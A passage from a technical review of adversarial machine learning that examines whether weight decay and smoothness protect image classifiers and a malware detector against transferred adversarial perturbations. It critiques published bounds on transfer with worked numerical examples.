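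Without weight decay, the effective rate would drift towards zero. Changing the length of $w$ doesn't change the output, so the gradient is perpendicular to $w$, and a perpendicular step can only lengthen it. For example, a perpendicular step of length 1 increases the length of a weight vector from 10 to about 10.05. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and the two effects balance at a weight norm proportional to $(\eta/\lambda)^{1/4}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay.

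Putting that norm into $\eta / \lVert w \rVert_2^2$ gives an effective learning rate proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. Van Laarhoven's paper has $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, which must be a slip because it contradicts his formulas and his finding that the best $\eta$ is inversely proportional to $\lambda$. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) gives the rate as $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$. At Zimmer and Karame's default settings of $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, ignoring momentum, this rate is 0.01, so each step changes the weights by about 1% of their length. With a tenth of the weight decay, the change would be about 0.3%.

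In a batch-normalised network, reducing the weight decay has much the same effect as reducing the learning rate. This may partly explain why Zimmer and Karame found that both changes made deep image networks harder to fool with transferred perturbations.

Van Laarhoven tested the theory on a CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional layers. When he rescaled the weights to length 1 after every update, so that weight decay could no longer change the effective learning rate, the strength of the decay made almost no difference to the test error unless the decay was very strong. He measured only accuracy on clean images. The cancellation does not apply to the last layer's $\gamma$, because no later normalisation removes its scale. Weight decay can still shrink that parameter, which controls the size of the scores.

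Later work has extended the argument to networks that are not fully scale-invariant. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 networks with several starting learning rates, then lowered the rate to the same small value in every run. Runs with the same weight decay ended with the same weight norm and training loss but different test errors, and the lowest errors came from large starting rates. The final norm therefore can't explain why weight decay helps. Networks trained with weight decay could still fit their training data perfectly, so in this sense it did not limit their capacity.

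Once a network classifies all its training data correctly, it can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss just by enlarging its weights. D'Angelo and colleagues propose that weight decay prevents this, so the loss stays above zero and the random choice of training batches keeps disturbing the weights. They conjecture that this noise, together with a large learning rate, acts as a penalty on the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs.

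The derivatives here are taken with respect to the weights, not the input, so a network can be insensitive to small changes in its weights and still be easy to fool with small changes to an image. Weight decay may reduce sensitivity to the input more directly under some optimisers. D'Angelo and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zhang and colleagues in which weight decay approximated a penalty on the input Jacobian under an optimiser inspired by second-order methods. Most image networks are trained with simpler optimisers.

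### Low-norm networks that are provably fragile

Rescaling shows that a small norm need not help, but a network with the smallest norm for a given margin could still be robust. A linear classifier with the smallest norm is robust, because the smallest $\lVert w \rVert_2$ that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side also puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that the smallest norm does not guarantee robustness in ReLU networks, even those with only two layers.

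An example with $d$ training points illustrates the problem. Each point lies at distance $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin along its own axis, and half the points have the label $+1$ and half $-1$. With 784 dimensions, the size of a small digit image, that distance is 28. Two networks each have one neuron per point and a final layer that adds or subtracts the neurons' outputs according to the labels. Both give every training point a score exactly equal to its label.

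In the first network, each neuron has a bias of $-1$ and stays off until the input moves well along its axis. At any training point only one neuron is on, and no perturbation shorter than 14 can change the label. The second network has no biases and first-layer weights half as large, and the sum of its squared parameters is 785, compared with 1,572 for the first. But at each training point all the other neurons are exactly at their threshold, so the slightest push turns them on. An attacker can start from a positive point and move 0.14 along each of the 392 negative axes. Each neuron on those axes then lowers the score by about 0.005, and together they lower it by 2, from $+1$ to $-1$. This perturbation has a length of 2.83.

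Their theorem shows that training leads to this kind of fragility under certain assumptions. The network has two layers with ReLU activations and can be of any width. Training minimises the logistic or exponential loss by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and continues after the network classifies every training example correctly. Earlier results by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky show that the parameters $\theta$ then approach the direction of a solution to

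$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i N_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

where $N_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's score for example $i$ and $y_i$ is its label. The solution satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be the true minimum. The preference for low norms comes from gradient flow itself, without any weight decay. The actual weights grow without limit during this process, and the norm is small only in relation to the margin.

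The remaining assumptions concern the data. The training points must all have length $\sqrt{d}$ and be nearly orthogonal to one another, each class must make up at least a fixed share of them, and there can't be too many. Vardi and colleagues then prove that one perturbation, added to or subtracted from the input depending on its label, flips the label of every training example. Its direction is

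$$z \propto \sum_i y_i x_i$$

and its length is at most of the order of $\sqrt{d/m}$ for $m$ training points. A more robust network exists for the same data, one that only perturbations with a length of the order of $\sqrt{d}$ can fool.

The theorem severely limits the number of training points. Even if the data were perfectly orthogonal, CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions would allow only 1,024 training images, and the real training set has 50,000 that are far from orthogonal. The theorem can cover larger datasets because only the examples with the smallest margin need to meet its conditions. Vardi and colleagues also ran experiments beyond the limit, using random points with random labels in up to 1,000 dimensions. With as many as $d^{1.5}$ points, a single short perturbation still flipped every example at or near the smallest margin, and these made up at least 92% of the data. Widening the network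 from 100 to 8,000 neurons barely changed the perturbation length required.

### A harmful direction that networks share

The formula for $z$ depends on the training points and their labels but not on the network. Any two networks that meet the assumptions and train on the same data are therefore vulnerable to the same perturbation, whatever their widths and starting weights. Vardi and colleagues say this matches the transfer that researchers see in practice.

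An attacker usually has different training data from the target. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) allows for this by assuming that the data come from $k$ clusters. Each cluster has one label, and its points are spread around its centre with Gaussian noise. The centres have length $\sqrt{d}$ and are nearly orthogonal. The network and training method are as before, and the training set needs roughly enough examples to include every cluster. The harmful direction is now the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. This direction depends only on the data distribution, so a surrogate and a target trained on separate samples would share it.

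The earlier theorem covered only training examples, but this one also covers new test images. The trained network classifies almost all test points correctly, but a perturbation with a length of the order of $\sqrt{d/k}$ flips its classification of nearly all of them. With many clusters, this is far less than $\sqrt{d}$, the order of length needed to fool the most robust networks. The trained network is easier to fool because its score near any given point depends on movement along all $k$ cluster centres at once, while the robust network's score depends only on movement along that point's own cluster centre. Frei and colleagues note that when the clusters are tight, a simple nearest-neighbour classifier would be as accurate as the trained network and much harder to fool.

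These assumptions are also far from real images. In 3,072 dimensions they allow at most nine clusters, even if the centres are exactly orthogonal and the noise moves each point only about 1 unit from a centre of length 55. The perturbation is short only when there are many clusters, so the result describes what happens as the dimension grows very large and gives no useful number for CIFAR-10.

In both theorems, an attacker could estimate the harmful direction without training a surrogate. If the classes are balanced, it is the average of the positive examples minus the average of the negative ones. Galloway and colleagues trained logistic classifiers with weight decay, and their weight vectors pointed in almost this direction. A linear classifier's worst perturbation is determined by its weights, so two such classifiers trained on different samples would have nearly identical worst perturbations.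 Weight decay can therefore increase the size of the perturbation an attacker needs while making its direction easier to guess.

An L2 penalty also favours low norms, so there is little reason to expect it to steer training away from these fragile solutions, though the theorems do not compare training with and without weight decay.

### Where weight decay does help

Weight decay can make a network more robust in directions in which the training data do not vary. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) assumes that all the data lie exactly on a linear subspace with fewer dimensions than the input. The network is a two-layer ReLU network without biases, and ordinary or stochastic gradient descent trains only the first layer.

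Gradient descent changes each weight vector by adding multiples of the training points, which all lie in the subspace, so the part of the weight vector perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value. That random part affects the score whenever an input leaves the subspace. Melamed and colleagues prove that the score's gradient in the perpendicular directions is large if the data leave many dimensions unused. If the unused dimensions also far outnumber the neurons, moving any input in the subspace along a single perpendicular direction can flip its label, although how far it must move depends on the input.

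With an L2 penalty, every training step multiplies the leftover part by $1 - \eta\lambda$, and nothing in the data pushes it back up. After $T$ steps, the perpendicular gradient is at most

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^T \sqrt{\frac{2k\ell}{md}}$$

with high probability, where $\ell$ is the number of unused dimensions, $m$ is now the number of neurons and $k$ is the number of neurons that are on. Unlike a uniform rescaling, this shrinks one part of each weight vector while the data maintain the rest, so it moves the boundary. Melamed and colleagues calculate how small the factor must be for a typical fooling perturbation to be about as long as the input itself. With 784 inputs, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, this takes about 74,000 steps.

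Real images only roughly meet the main assumption. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance, and in the MNIST digits, 153 of 784 do. The other directions contain the remaining 5%, so training still affects the weights in those directions.

Melamed and colleagues also tested a three-layer network on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. They reduced the starting weights of the first layer, which in their theory has the same effect on the perpendicular part as an L2 penalty. Unrestricted attacks and attacks perpendicular to the data then both needed larger perturbations. Smaller starting weights made almost no difference to attacks confined to the 32 dimensions of the data.

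This matters for transfer because the perpendicular direction comes from each network's own random starting weights. Two networks with independent starting weights would have almost unrelated directions, with a cosine between them of typically about 0.04 when there are 752 unused dimensions. A perturbation built from one network's leftover weights should therefore do little to another. The direction in the theorems of Vardi and Frei is made up of the data, so it lies inside the data subspace, where Melamed and colleagues' bound gives no protection. If real networks behave this way, weight decay would mostly remove weaknesses that a white-box attacker can exploit and leave those that networks share.

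## What decides whether a perturbation made on one model fools another?

The damage done by a small transferred perturbation depends on two quantities: the norm of the target's input gradient, and how closely that gradient aligns with the surrogate's. Small weights tend to reduce the norm, but training with them can also align the two gradients more closely. Demontis and colleagues derived the formula that combines the two effects. Later papers add curvature and Lipschitz constants to the theory, but two of their conclusions don't follow from their mathematics.

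### The rise in the target's loss

Let $g$ be the target's input gradient at an image and $\hat g$ the surrogate's. A small perturbation $\delta$ raises the target's loss by about $g \cdot \delta$. The attacker can't see $g$, so they maximise $\hat g \cdot \delta$ instead. Under an L2 budget, the best choice is to spend the whole budget along the surrogate's gradient, $\delta = \varepsilon\,\hat g / \lVert \hat g \rVert_2$. The target's loss then rises by

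$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\lVert \hat g \rVert_2} = \varepsilon\, R\, \lVert g \rVert_2$$

where $R$, the gradient alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters.

In a white-box attack the two gradients are the same, so $R$ is 1 and the loss rises by $\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_2$. Under this approximation, no other perturbation within the budget can raise it more. A transferred perturbation therefore achieves a fraction $R$ of the white-box rise.

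On CIFAR-10, Zimmer and Karame measured a median alignment (cosine) of about 0.25 between a surrogate trained at the default learning rate and targets trained at fairly high rates. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.018. The transferred perturbation therefore does a quarter of the damage of a white-box one, but about 14 times as much as random noise of the same length.

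Under an L-infinity budget, only the signs of the surrogate's gradient matter. Perturbing pixels where the two models' gradient signs agree raises the target's loss, and perturbing the others lowers it. If the agreeing pixels account for 65% of the L1 norm of the target's gradient $g$, the net rise in loss is 30% (65% minus 35%) of the white-box maximum.

### Which of these quantities depend on the weights?

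Demontis and colleagues predict transfer from three measures: the norm of the target's input gradient, the alignment between the surrogate's and target's input gradients, and the variability of the surrogate's loss.

The target's weights limit the norm of its gradient. If the network's scores have a Lipschitz constant of $L$, the norm of the cross-entropy loss's gradient is at most $\sqrt{2}\,L$, and the product of the layers' spectral norms limits $L$. The gradient can still grow as the weights shrink, as it can in logistic regression.

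Alignment depends on both models. Multiplying all the scores of a two-class model by a positive number changes the length of its gradient but not its direction, so rescaling does not affect alignment. Weight decay can affect it only if training produces a function that differs by more than scale. Unlike the gradient norm, alignment can be compared across any two surrogates, even a support vector machine and a neural network.

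The third measure concerns the surrogate alone. An attacker could train many surrogates on different samples of the same kind of data and record each one's loss at the same point. The variability is the variance of those losses:

$$V = \mathbb{E}[\hat\ell^{\,2}] - \mathbb{E}[\hat\ell\,]^2$$

Losses of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 have a variance of about 0.007, while losses of 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8 have the same mean but a variance of about 0.43. $V$ does not appear in the formula for the rise in loss, which assumes a fixed surrogate and one small step. $V$ still matters because a real attack takes many steps and may end at a peak in the loss that is specific to that surrogate's training sample. A regularised surrogate tends to have fewer such peaks.

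$V$ is a poor guide to transfer when surrogates differ only in the scale of their scores. Demontis and colleagues attack with the loss $-y f(x)$, where $f$ is the score and $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Halving all the weights of a linear surrogate, including its bias, cuts $V$, the variance of this loss, to a quarter but leaves the perturbation unchanged.

### When halving the sensitivity helps the attacker

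Suppose, with invented numbers and a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ of 1, that regularising a target model halves its gradient norm but raises its alignment with the attacker's surrogate from 0.3 to 0.7.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the target's gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Alignment with the surrogate | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Rise in loss, white-box attack | 2 | 1 |
| Rise in loss, transferred perturbation | 0.6 | 0.7 |

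The worst case has halved, but the transferred perturbation does slightly more damage than before. The product $R \lVert g \rVert_2$ is the length of the component of the target's gradient along the surrogate's direction, which grew from 0.6 to 0.7. The perpendicular component, which only an attacker with access to the target could exploit, shrank from 1.91 to 0.71.

A simple model suggests how regularisation could do this. Assume that each model's gradient is the sum of a shared part, which any model trained on this kind of data would have, and a private part, which comes from its own random starting weights and training sample. Let both parts have length 1 in both models, and let all the private parts be at right angles to each other and to the shared part. With a budget of 1, changing one part at a time gives these results:

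| Change | Norm of the target's gradient | Alignment | Transferred rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Halve the target's private part | 1.12 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Halve the target's shared part | 1.12 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Halve the surrogate's private part | 1.41 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Halve both private parts | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Halving the target's private part makes its gradient shorter and better aligned. These two effects cancel exactly under transfer, so the change helps only against white-box attacks. Halving the shared part shortens the gradient by the same amount but also halves the transferred rise. Measuring the gradient norm alone therefore could not distinguish the two defences. The random weights that weight decay removes, as Melamed and colleagues showed, would belong to the private part. The harmful directions described by Vardi, Frei and colleagues would be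 shared because they come from the data.

The surrogate's private part, which the target does not share, has the opposite effect. The attacker wastes some of the perturbation budget on it, so regularising it away makes the perturbation more damaging to the target. This would explain why Demontis and colleagues found that perturbations from regularised surrogates transferred better.

A rise in loss is not yet a changed label. If a two-class target's score is roughly linear and the image lies at distance $r$ from the boundary, a transferred perturbation covers a distance of $\varepsilon R$ towards it. The label flips when

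$$R > \frac{r}{\varepsilon}$$

Suppose that the loss in the first example is $-y f(x)$, so that its gradient has the same length as the gradient of the score, and that the score is 0.65 both before and after regularisation. The distance to the boundary doubles from 0.325 to 0.65. Before regularisation, the transferred perturbation moved the input 0.3 towards the boundary and failed. Afterwards it moves the input 0.7 in that direction and succeeds, although the model is twice as robust by the usual measure.

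The condition also explains why attackers who rely on transfer use their whole budget. A perturbation that barely crosses the surrogate's boundary is usually too short to cross the target's. If an image is 1 unit from each model's boundary and the alignment is 0.25, the perturbation needs a length of 4 to reach the target's boundary. Demontis and colleagues therefore compute perturbations that the surrogate misclassifies with as much confidence as the budget allows.

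Since alignment can't exceed 1, a large enough cut in the gradient norm always lowers the transferred rise. In the example, cutting the norm below 0.6, a reduction by a factor of more than 3.3, would lower it even if the two gradients became perfectly aligned. With a starting alignment of 0.25, the norm would have to shrink by a factor of more than 4. A smaller cut helps only if the alignment grows by a smaller factor than the norm shrinks.

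### Curvature and the limits of alignment

All of this assumes the loss is linear in the input, but the target's gradient can change as the input moves. Let $\beta$ be the maximum rate of that change, which is smaller for smoother models. The true rise in loss then differs from $\varepsilon R \lVert g \rVert_2$ by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta\varepsilon^2$.

With the predicted rise of 0.6 and a budget of 1, the true rise is between 0.5 and 0.7 if $\beta$ is 0.2, but could be anywhere from −4.4 to 5.6 if $\beta$ is 10. Alignment therefore determines the outcome for a smooth target but may predict almost nothing for a sharply curved one.

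Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *TRS*, a paper on training ensembles whose members share few adversarial examples, that two models can have decision boundaries that run arbitrarily close together even though their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. For example, the boundaries could be two staircases, one shifted by half a step so that it runs level wherever the other climbs. A perturbation that crosses the whole staircase region fools both models. Smoothness rules this out by limiting how quickly the gradients can change direction. If two smooth models have perpendicular gradients at the image, the gradients stay nearly perpendicular throughout a small perturbation budget.

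Yang and colleagues proved an upper and a lower bound on the joint transfer rate. Both concern attacks that aim for one chosen wrong class, and they derived similar bounds for attacks that accept any wrong class. The upper bound is

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_s + \xi_t}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1 + R_{\max}}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\xi_s$ and $\xi_t$ are the average losses of the surrogate and the target on clean data, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss either model assigns to the chosen class on a clean input. $B$ is a limit on the gradient norm of both models, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest alignment at any input. The bound applies only if the denominator is positive.

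The square root equals $\cos(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two models' gradients. Every perturbation is at least $\theta/2$ away from one of these gradients, so on at least one model it has at most $\cos(\theta/2)$ of its full first-order effect on the chosen class. Even if the true class's loss changes in the way that most helps the attack, this model can switch to the chosen class only if its clean loss on the true class was at least as large as the denominator. By Markov's inequality, the share of inputs with a loss this high is at most the average loss divided by the denominator. Adding these limits for the two models gives the bound.

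Take $\ell_{\min} = 2$, $B = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and an average loss of 0.1 for each model. These are illustrative values.

| | Identical gradients | Perpendicular gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth models ($\beta = 0.2$) | 21% | 18% |
| Less smooth models ($\beta = 3$) | 80% | 50% |

Making the gradients perpendicular lowers the bound only from 21% to 18% for the smooth pair, although the linear formula predicts no rise in the target's loss. The bound stays high because it covers every perturbation in the budget, including one designed to fool both models. A perturbation pointing halfway between two perpendicular gradients still has 71% of its full effect on each model. The theorem requires accurate models, small gradients and low curvature for low transfer, and perpendicular gradients can't substitute for these.

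The lower bound is

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge (1-\alpha) - (e_s + e_t) - \frac{\varepsilon(1+\alpha) + c_s(1-\alpha)}{c_t + \varepsilon} - \frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{c_t + \varepsilon}\sqrt{2 - 2R_{\min}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the attack's failure rate on the surrogate, $e_s$ and $e_t$ are the two models' error rates on clean data, and $R_{\min}$ is the lowest alignment at any input. The terms $c_s$ and $c_t$ compare each model's losses before and after the attack, relative to its gradient norm. Higher curvature raises $c_s$ and lowers $c_t$, and both changes weaken the bound.

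Yang and colleagues argue that $c_t$ is small in practice. If the attack also never fails on the surrogate and the surrogate's loss is exactly linear, so that $c_s = -\varepsilon$, the bound simplifies to $1 - (e_s + e_t) - \sqrt{2 - 2R_{\min}}$. For models that make no errors on clean data, an alignment of at least 0.9 everywhere then guarantees that at least 55% of perturbations transfer. The guarantee falls to zero at an alignment of 0.5, and Zimmer and Karame measured a median alignment of 0.25. When the surrogate and the target are the same network, every successful perturbation transfers, but the full formula still gives a bound of zero or less as long as $c_t + \varepsilon$ is positive.

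The two bounds are more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for making numerical predictions. They don't strictly apply to ReLU networks, because the gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, so no finite $\beta$ exists.

### Do less smooth targets resist transfer?

Yang and colleagues conclude that smoother models share fewer adversarial examples, but Zimmer and Karame draw the opposite conclusion from the same upper bound on transfer. Their Proposition 1 claims that this bound falls as the target becomes less smooth, and they use it to explain why less regularised networks resisted transferred perturbations better in their experiments.

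They give each model its own constants. In the notation used above, the printed bound is

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_s}{\ell_s - \varepsilon B_s(1+q) - \sigma_s\varepsilon^2} + \frac{\xi_t}{\ell_t - \varepsilon B_t(1+q) - \sigma_t\varepsilon^2}, \qquad q = \sqrt{\frac{1+R_{\max}}{2}}$$

where $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are each model's smallest loss on any wrong class, and $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_t$ measure their curvature. The target's curvature is subtracted in the denominator. Raising it makes the denominator smaller and the bound larger, which contradicts the proposition if nothing else changes.

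Zimmer and Karame argue that weaker regularisation also reduces the alignment. For the proposition to hold, this reduction would have to outweigh the effect of the higher curvature. The table uses the same illustrative values as before and keeps the surrogate's curvature at 1.

| Target's curvature | Highest alignment | Upper bound on transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 23% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 40% |
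| 3 | 0 | 36% |
| 3 | −0.95 | 23% |

Lowering the alignment to zero offsets only a small part of the increase. To bring the bound back to 23%, the two models' gradients would have to point in nearly opposite directions at every input. A smaller increase in curvature would be easier to offset, but whether the bound rises or falls depends on the numbers, and the proposition states no condition on them. Two other parts of the bound may also raise it. The target's gradient limit $B_t$ can grow with its curvature, and clean accuracy fell at the lowest learning rates, which suggests a higher average loss in the numerator.

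The proof in the appendix of the extended version doesn't resolve the conflict. It replaces the shared constants in Yang and colleagues' bound with separate ones for each model, which gives a smaller number. But a smaller number isn't automatically a valid upper bound, since a probability known to be below 30% may not be below 20%. This step is easy to repair, because the argument from Markov's inequality also works with separate constants.

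The next step has the same flaw and is harder to fix. Zimmer and Karame replace $\beta$, which limits how fast the gradient changes anywhere, with the largest curvature found at points in the data distribution. They note that this local value can't exceed the global one, so the substitution again makes the bound smaller. But perturbed images may fall outside the data distribution, where the curvature may be higher. In a ReLU network, curvature calculated at single points also misses the jumps in the gradient. Even if both steps were sound, the curvature would still be subtracted in the denominator.

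In the published AAAI version of their paper, Zimmer and Karame give the same proposition and bound, and refer readers to the extended version for the proof. They explain in a footnote that, unlike Yang and colleagues, they allow the two models to differ in smoothness and gradient size. The published version does not add a condition on how far the alignment must fall.

The bound also can't cover the budget in their experiments. That budget allows an L2 length of 1.74, so the bound's denominator subtracts about three times the curvature from the smallest wrong-class loss. If a ten-class model misclassifies even one clean image in the distribution, it gives the wrong class a probability of at least 10%, so that smallest loss is no more than 2.3. The denominator can then be positive only if the curvature is below about 0.76, even if the gradient term is zero. The scale on Zimmer and Karame's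 plot of measured curvature runs to 75.

They also cite Demontis and colleagues for the idea that perturbations from smooth surrogates transfer poorly to targets with more variable loss. The illustration in that paper shows nearly the reverse. A perturbation computed on a low-complexity surrogate fools both the low- and high-complexity targets, and the failure occurs when the surrogate is complex.

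For query attacks, Zimmer and Karame use a different result, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which gives the shortest perturbation that could raise the loss by an amount $c$:

$$\lVert \delta \rVert \ge \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert} - \frac{2\sigma c^2}{\lVert g \rVert^3}$$

With $c = 1$ and a gradient norm of 2, the minimum length is 0.45 if the curvature $\sigma$ is 0.2, and 0.25 if it is 1. Zimmer and Karame conclude from this that smooth models resist query attacks better. But this minimum does not depend on how the attacker finds the perturbation, so it also protects a smooth target against transferred ones. A less smooth target can resist transferred perturbations better only if the surrogate's perturbation points in a direction that does the target little harm.

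The linear formula explains Zimmer and Karame's experiments better than the bound does. When they lowered the target's learning rate and kept the surrogate fixed, the median alignment fell from about 0.25 towards zero. At zero alignment, the first-order rise in the target's loss disappears, however long its gradient is, though curvature could still cause some damage. If the alignment fell from 0.25 to 0.05, the gradient would have to be five times as long for a transferred perturbation to do the same damage.

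These measurements of curvature and alignment cover only changes in the learning rate. With batch normalisation, less weight decay could plausibly lower the alignment in the same way, but Zimmer and Karame report no measurement of this. They cite as general support a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that stronger regularisation tends to come with higher alignment, though how much higher depends on the regulariser.

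### Do models with low Lipschitz constants fail together?

In the LOTOS paper, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect more transfer between networks with capped layer norms. Their Proposition 3.3 concerns two models whose losses both have a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$ with respect to the input. If $A(x)$ is an image perturbed to fool the surrogate, and $\mathcal{L}_s$ and $\mathcal{L}_t$ are the average losses of the surrogate and the target, then

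$$\lvert \mathcal{L}_s(A(x)) - \mathcal{L}_t(A(x)) \rvert \le 2L\varepsilon + \lvert \mathcal{L}_s(x) - \mathcal{L}_t(x) \rvert$$

A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can change each model's loss by at most $L\varepsilon$, so it can change the difference between the two losses by at most $2L\varepsilon$.

The inequality is correct, but two models can have similar losses on a perturbed image whether the perturbation fools both or neither. If both losses are 3, each model gives the true class a probability of about 5%, so in a ten-class problem some other class must have a higher probability, and the perturbation transfers. If both losses are 0.1, each model gives the true class a probability of about 90% and classifies the image correctly. The difference between the losses is zero in both cases.

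The same assumption also limits each model's loss, which favours the second case. With a clean loss of 0.1, a budget of 1 and $L = 0.5$, neither model's loss can exceed 0.6. A loss below about 0.69 means a probability above one half for the correct label, so both models must still classify the image correctly. As $L$ falls further, the models become more alike on perturbed images because neither reacts much.

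Lowering the upper limit also doesn't necessarily reduce the actual difference. With $L = 5$ and a budget of 1, the proposition allows the losses to drift apart by up to 10, but two networks could still have almost equal losses. The proposition leaves out gradient alignment, so it holds equally for two models that share no weaknesses.

The proposition is a particularly weak guide to the conditional transfer rate because it averages over all images, including the many on which both models may resist the perturbation. The conditional rate leaves out every image on which the surrogate resists it. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues conjecture that a lower Lipschitz constant "might imply" a higher transfer rate. Their evidence comes from experiments with capped ensembles, and the proposition adds little to it.

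They also give a more promising explanation. A cap restricts the weights training can choose from, so two networks trained under the same cap are more likely to end up with similar weights. In the simple model of shared and private gradients, the cap would remove much of each network's private part. Halving both private parts raised the alignment from 0.5 to 0.8 and the transferred rise from 0.71 to 0.89.

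A cap could also shrink the shared part. If it halved every part of both gradients, the alignment would stay at 0.5 and the transferred rise would drop from 0.71 to 0.35. The effect on the target therefore depends on which part shrinks more, and a high conditional rate doesn't show which one does. In the LOTOS experiments, a single capped network was harder to fool than an uncapped one when the perturbations came from separately trained surrogates, which suggests that the cap reduced more than the private part.

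## Did weight decay protect small models against transferred perturbations?

Weight decay protected small models on average, but by less than white-box tests suggested, and an attacker could undo much of the gain by regularising the surrogate too. Earlier studies had mostly compared perturbations of different lengths or did not test transfer. The best evidence comes from Demontis and colleagues, who tried the same transferred perturbations on strongly and weakly regularised versions of each model. On handwritten digits, strong regularisation lowered the error rate of a linear support vector machine (SVM) from 56% to 40%, averaged over ten surrogates. Perturbations from the most effective surrogate still made the strongly regularised SVM err 70% of the time.

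### Early signs in digit classifiers

The first evidence dates from the discovery of transfer in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues trained three linear classifiers on the MNIST digits with weight decay strengths of 0.0001, 0.01 and 1, along with several small neural networks. For each model, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed an image's label, then tested the perturbed images on the other models.

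The table gives the percentage of images that each linear classifier got wrong. Distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, so multiplying it by 28 gives the L2 length.

| Source of the perturbation | Distortion | Decay 0.0001 | Decay 0.01 | Decay 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean training images) | 0 | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 |
| Linear, decay 0.0001 | 0.062 | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 |
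| Linear, decay 0.01 | 0.1 | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 |
| Linear, decay 1 | 0.14 | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 |
| Network with two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.058 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 |

Perturbations from the least regularised classifier raised the error of the most regularised one only from 21.2% to 22.7%. In the other direction, the error rose from 6.7% to 71.9%, but those perturbations had more than twice the distortion, so the gap may not reflect strong protection. They were larger because the search stops as soon as the label changes, and a strongly regularised classifier needs a larger perturbation to change its label.

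Comparing results within a row avoids this problem, because all three classifiers receive the same images. The neural network's perturbations added 22 percentage points to the error of the least regularised classifier, 4 to that of the middle one and nothing to that of the most regularised. But perturbations from the most regularised classifier added 65 points to the error of the least regularised and 66 to that of the middle one, so a hundredfold increase in weight decay gave no extra protection against them. The most regularised classifier also misclassified a fifth of the clean digits.

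### Adversarial training takes over

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues compared an L1 weight penalty with adversarial training and preferred adversarial training. They used a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Adversarial training on MNIST worked well with an L-infinity budget of 0.25. An L1 penalty with a coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong, and training stalled with more than 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients let the network train but brought no benefit.

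They attributed the difference to where the weight norm enters the loss. Adversarial training puts it inside the loss on each example, as with the hinge loss, so the penalty can fade once the model is confident. Weight decay adds its penalty outside that loss, so it remains even when the model is confident.

Galloway and colleagues later disputed both the argument and the evidence. The penalty fades only when predictions are confident and correct, which is possible only with a small budget. With a medium budget such as 0.25, they found that logistic regression spends much of its training in the straight part of the loss curve, where the two penalties act alike. They also noted that the maxout result came from one figure from one trial, with no description of the network. Their own logistic classifier, trained with an L1 coefficient of 3.25, still had an error rate of only about 4% on clean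 images. Coefficients for a network layer and a logistic classifier aren't directly comparable, but the single maxout trial was weak evidence for dismissing weight decay in general.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested transfer between their original network and an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of images perturbed using the original network, and the original misclassified 40.9% of images perturbed using the adversarially trained one. They reported no transfer error rates for the L1 penalty.

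### Bounded weights in a malware detector

The reason to control weights was clearer in malware detection. Drebin, an Android malware detector, records which features an app contains, such as permissions and suspicious web addresses, and a linear SVM adds up their weights. If a few features have most of the total weight, a malware author needs to change only those to evade detection.

In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), Demontis, Melis and others trained a version of this detector with lower and upper limits on every weight, which makes its score depend on many features. If no weight is larger than $u$ in magnitude, changing $k$ features can shift the score by at most $ku$. For an app that scores 2 above the threshold, an attacker may evade detection with four changes if weights can reach 0.5, but needs at least 40 if the limit is 0.05.

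This limit is another case of the dual norm. The attacker can change only a limited number of features, which is an L1 budget when the features are binary, and the dual norm is the largest absolute weight. Ordinary weight decay also discourages very large weights, but it does not cap them.

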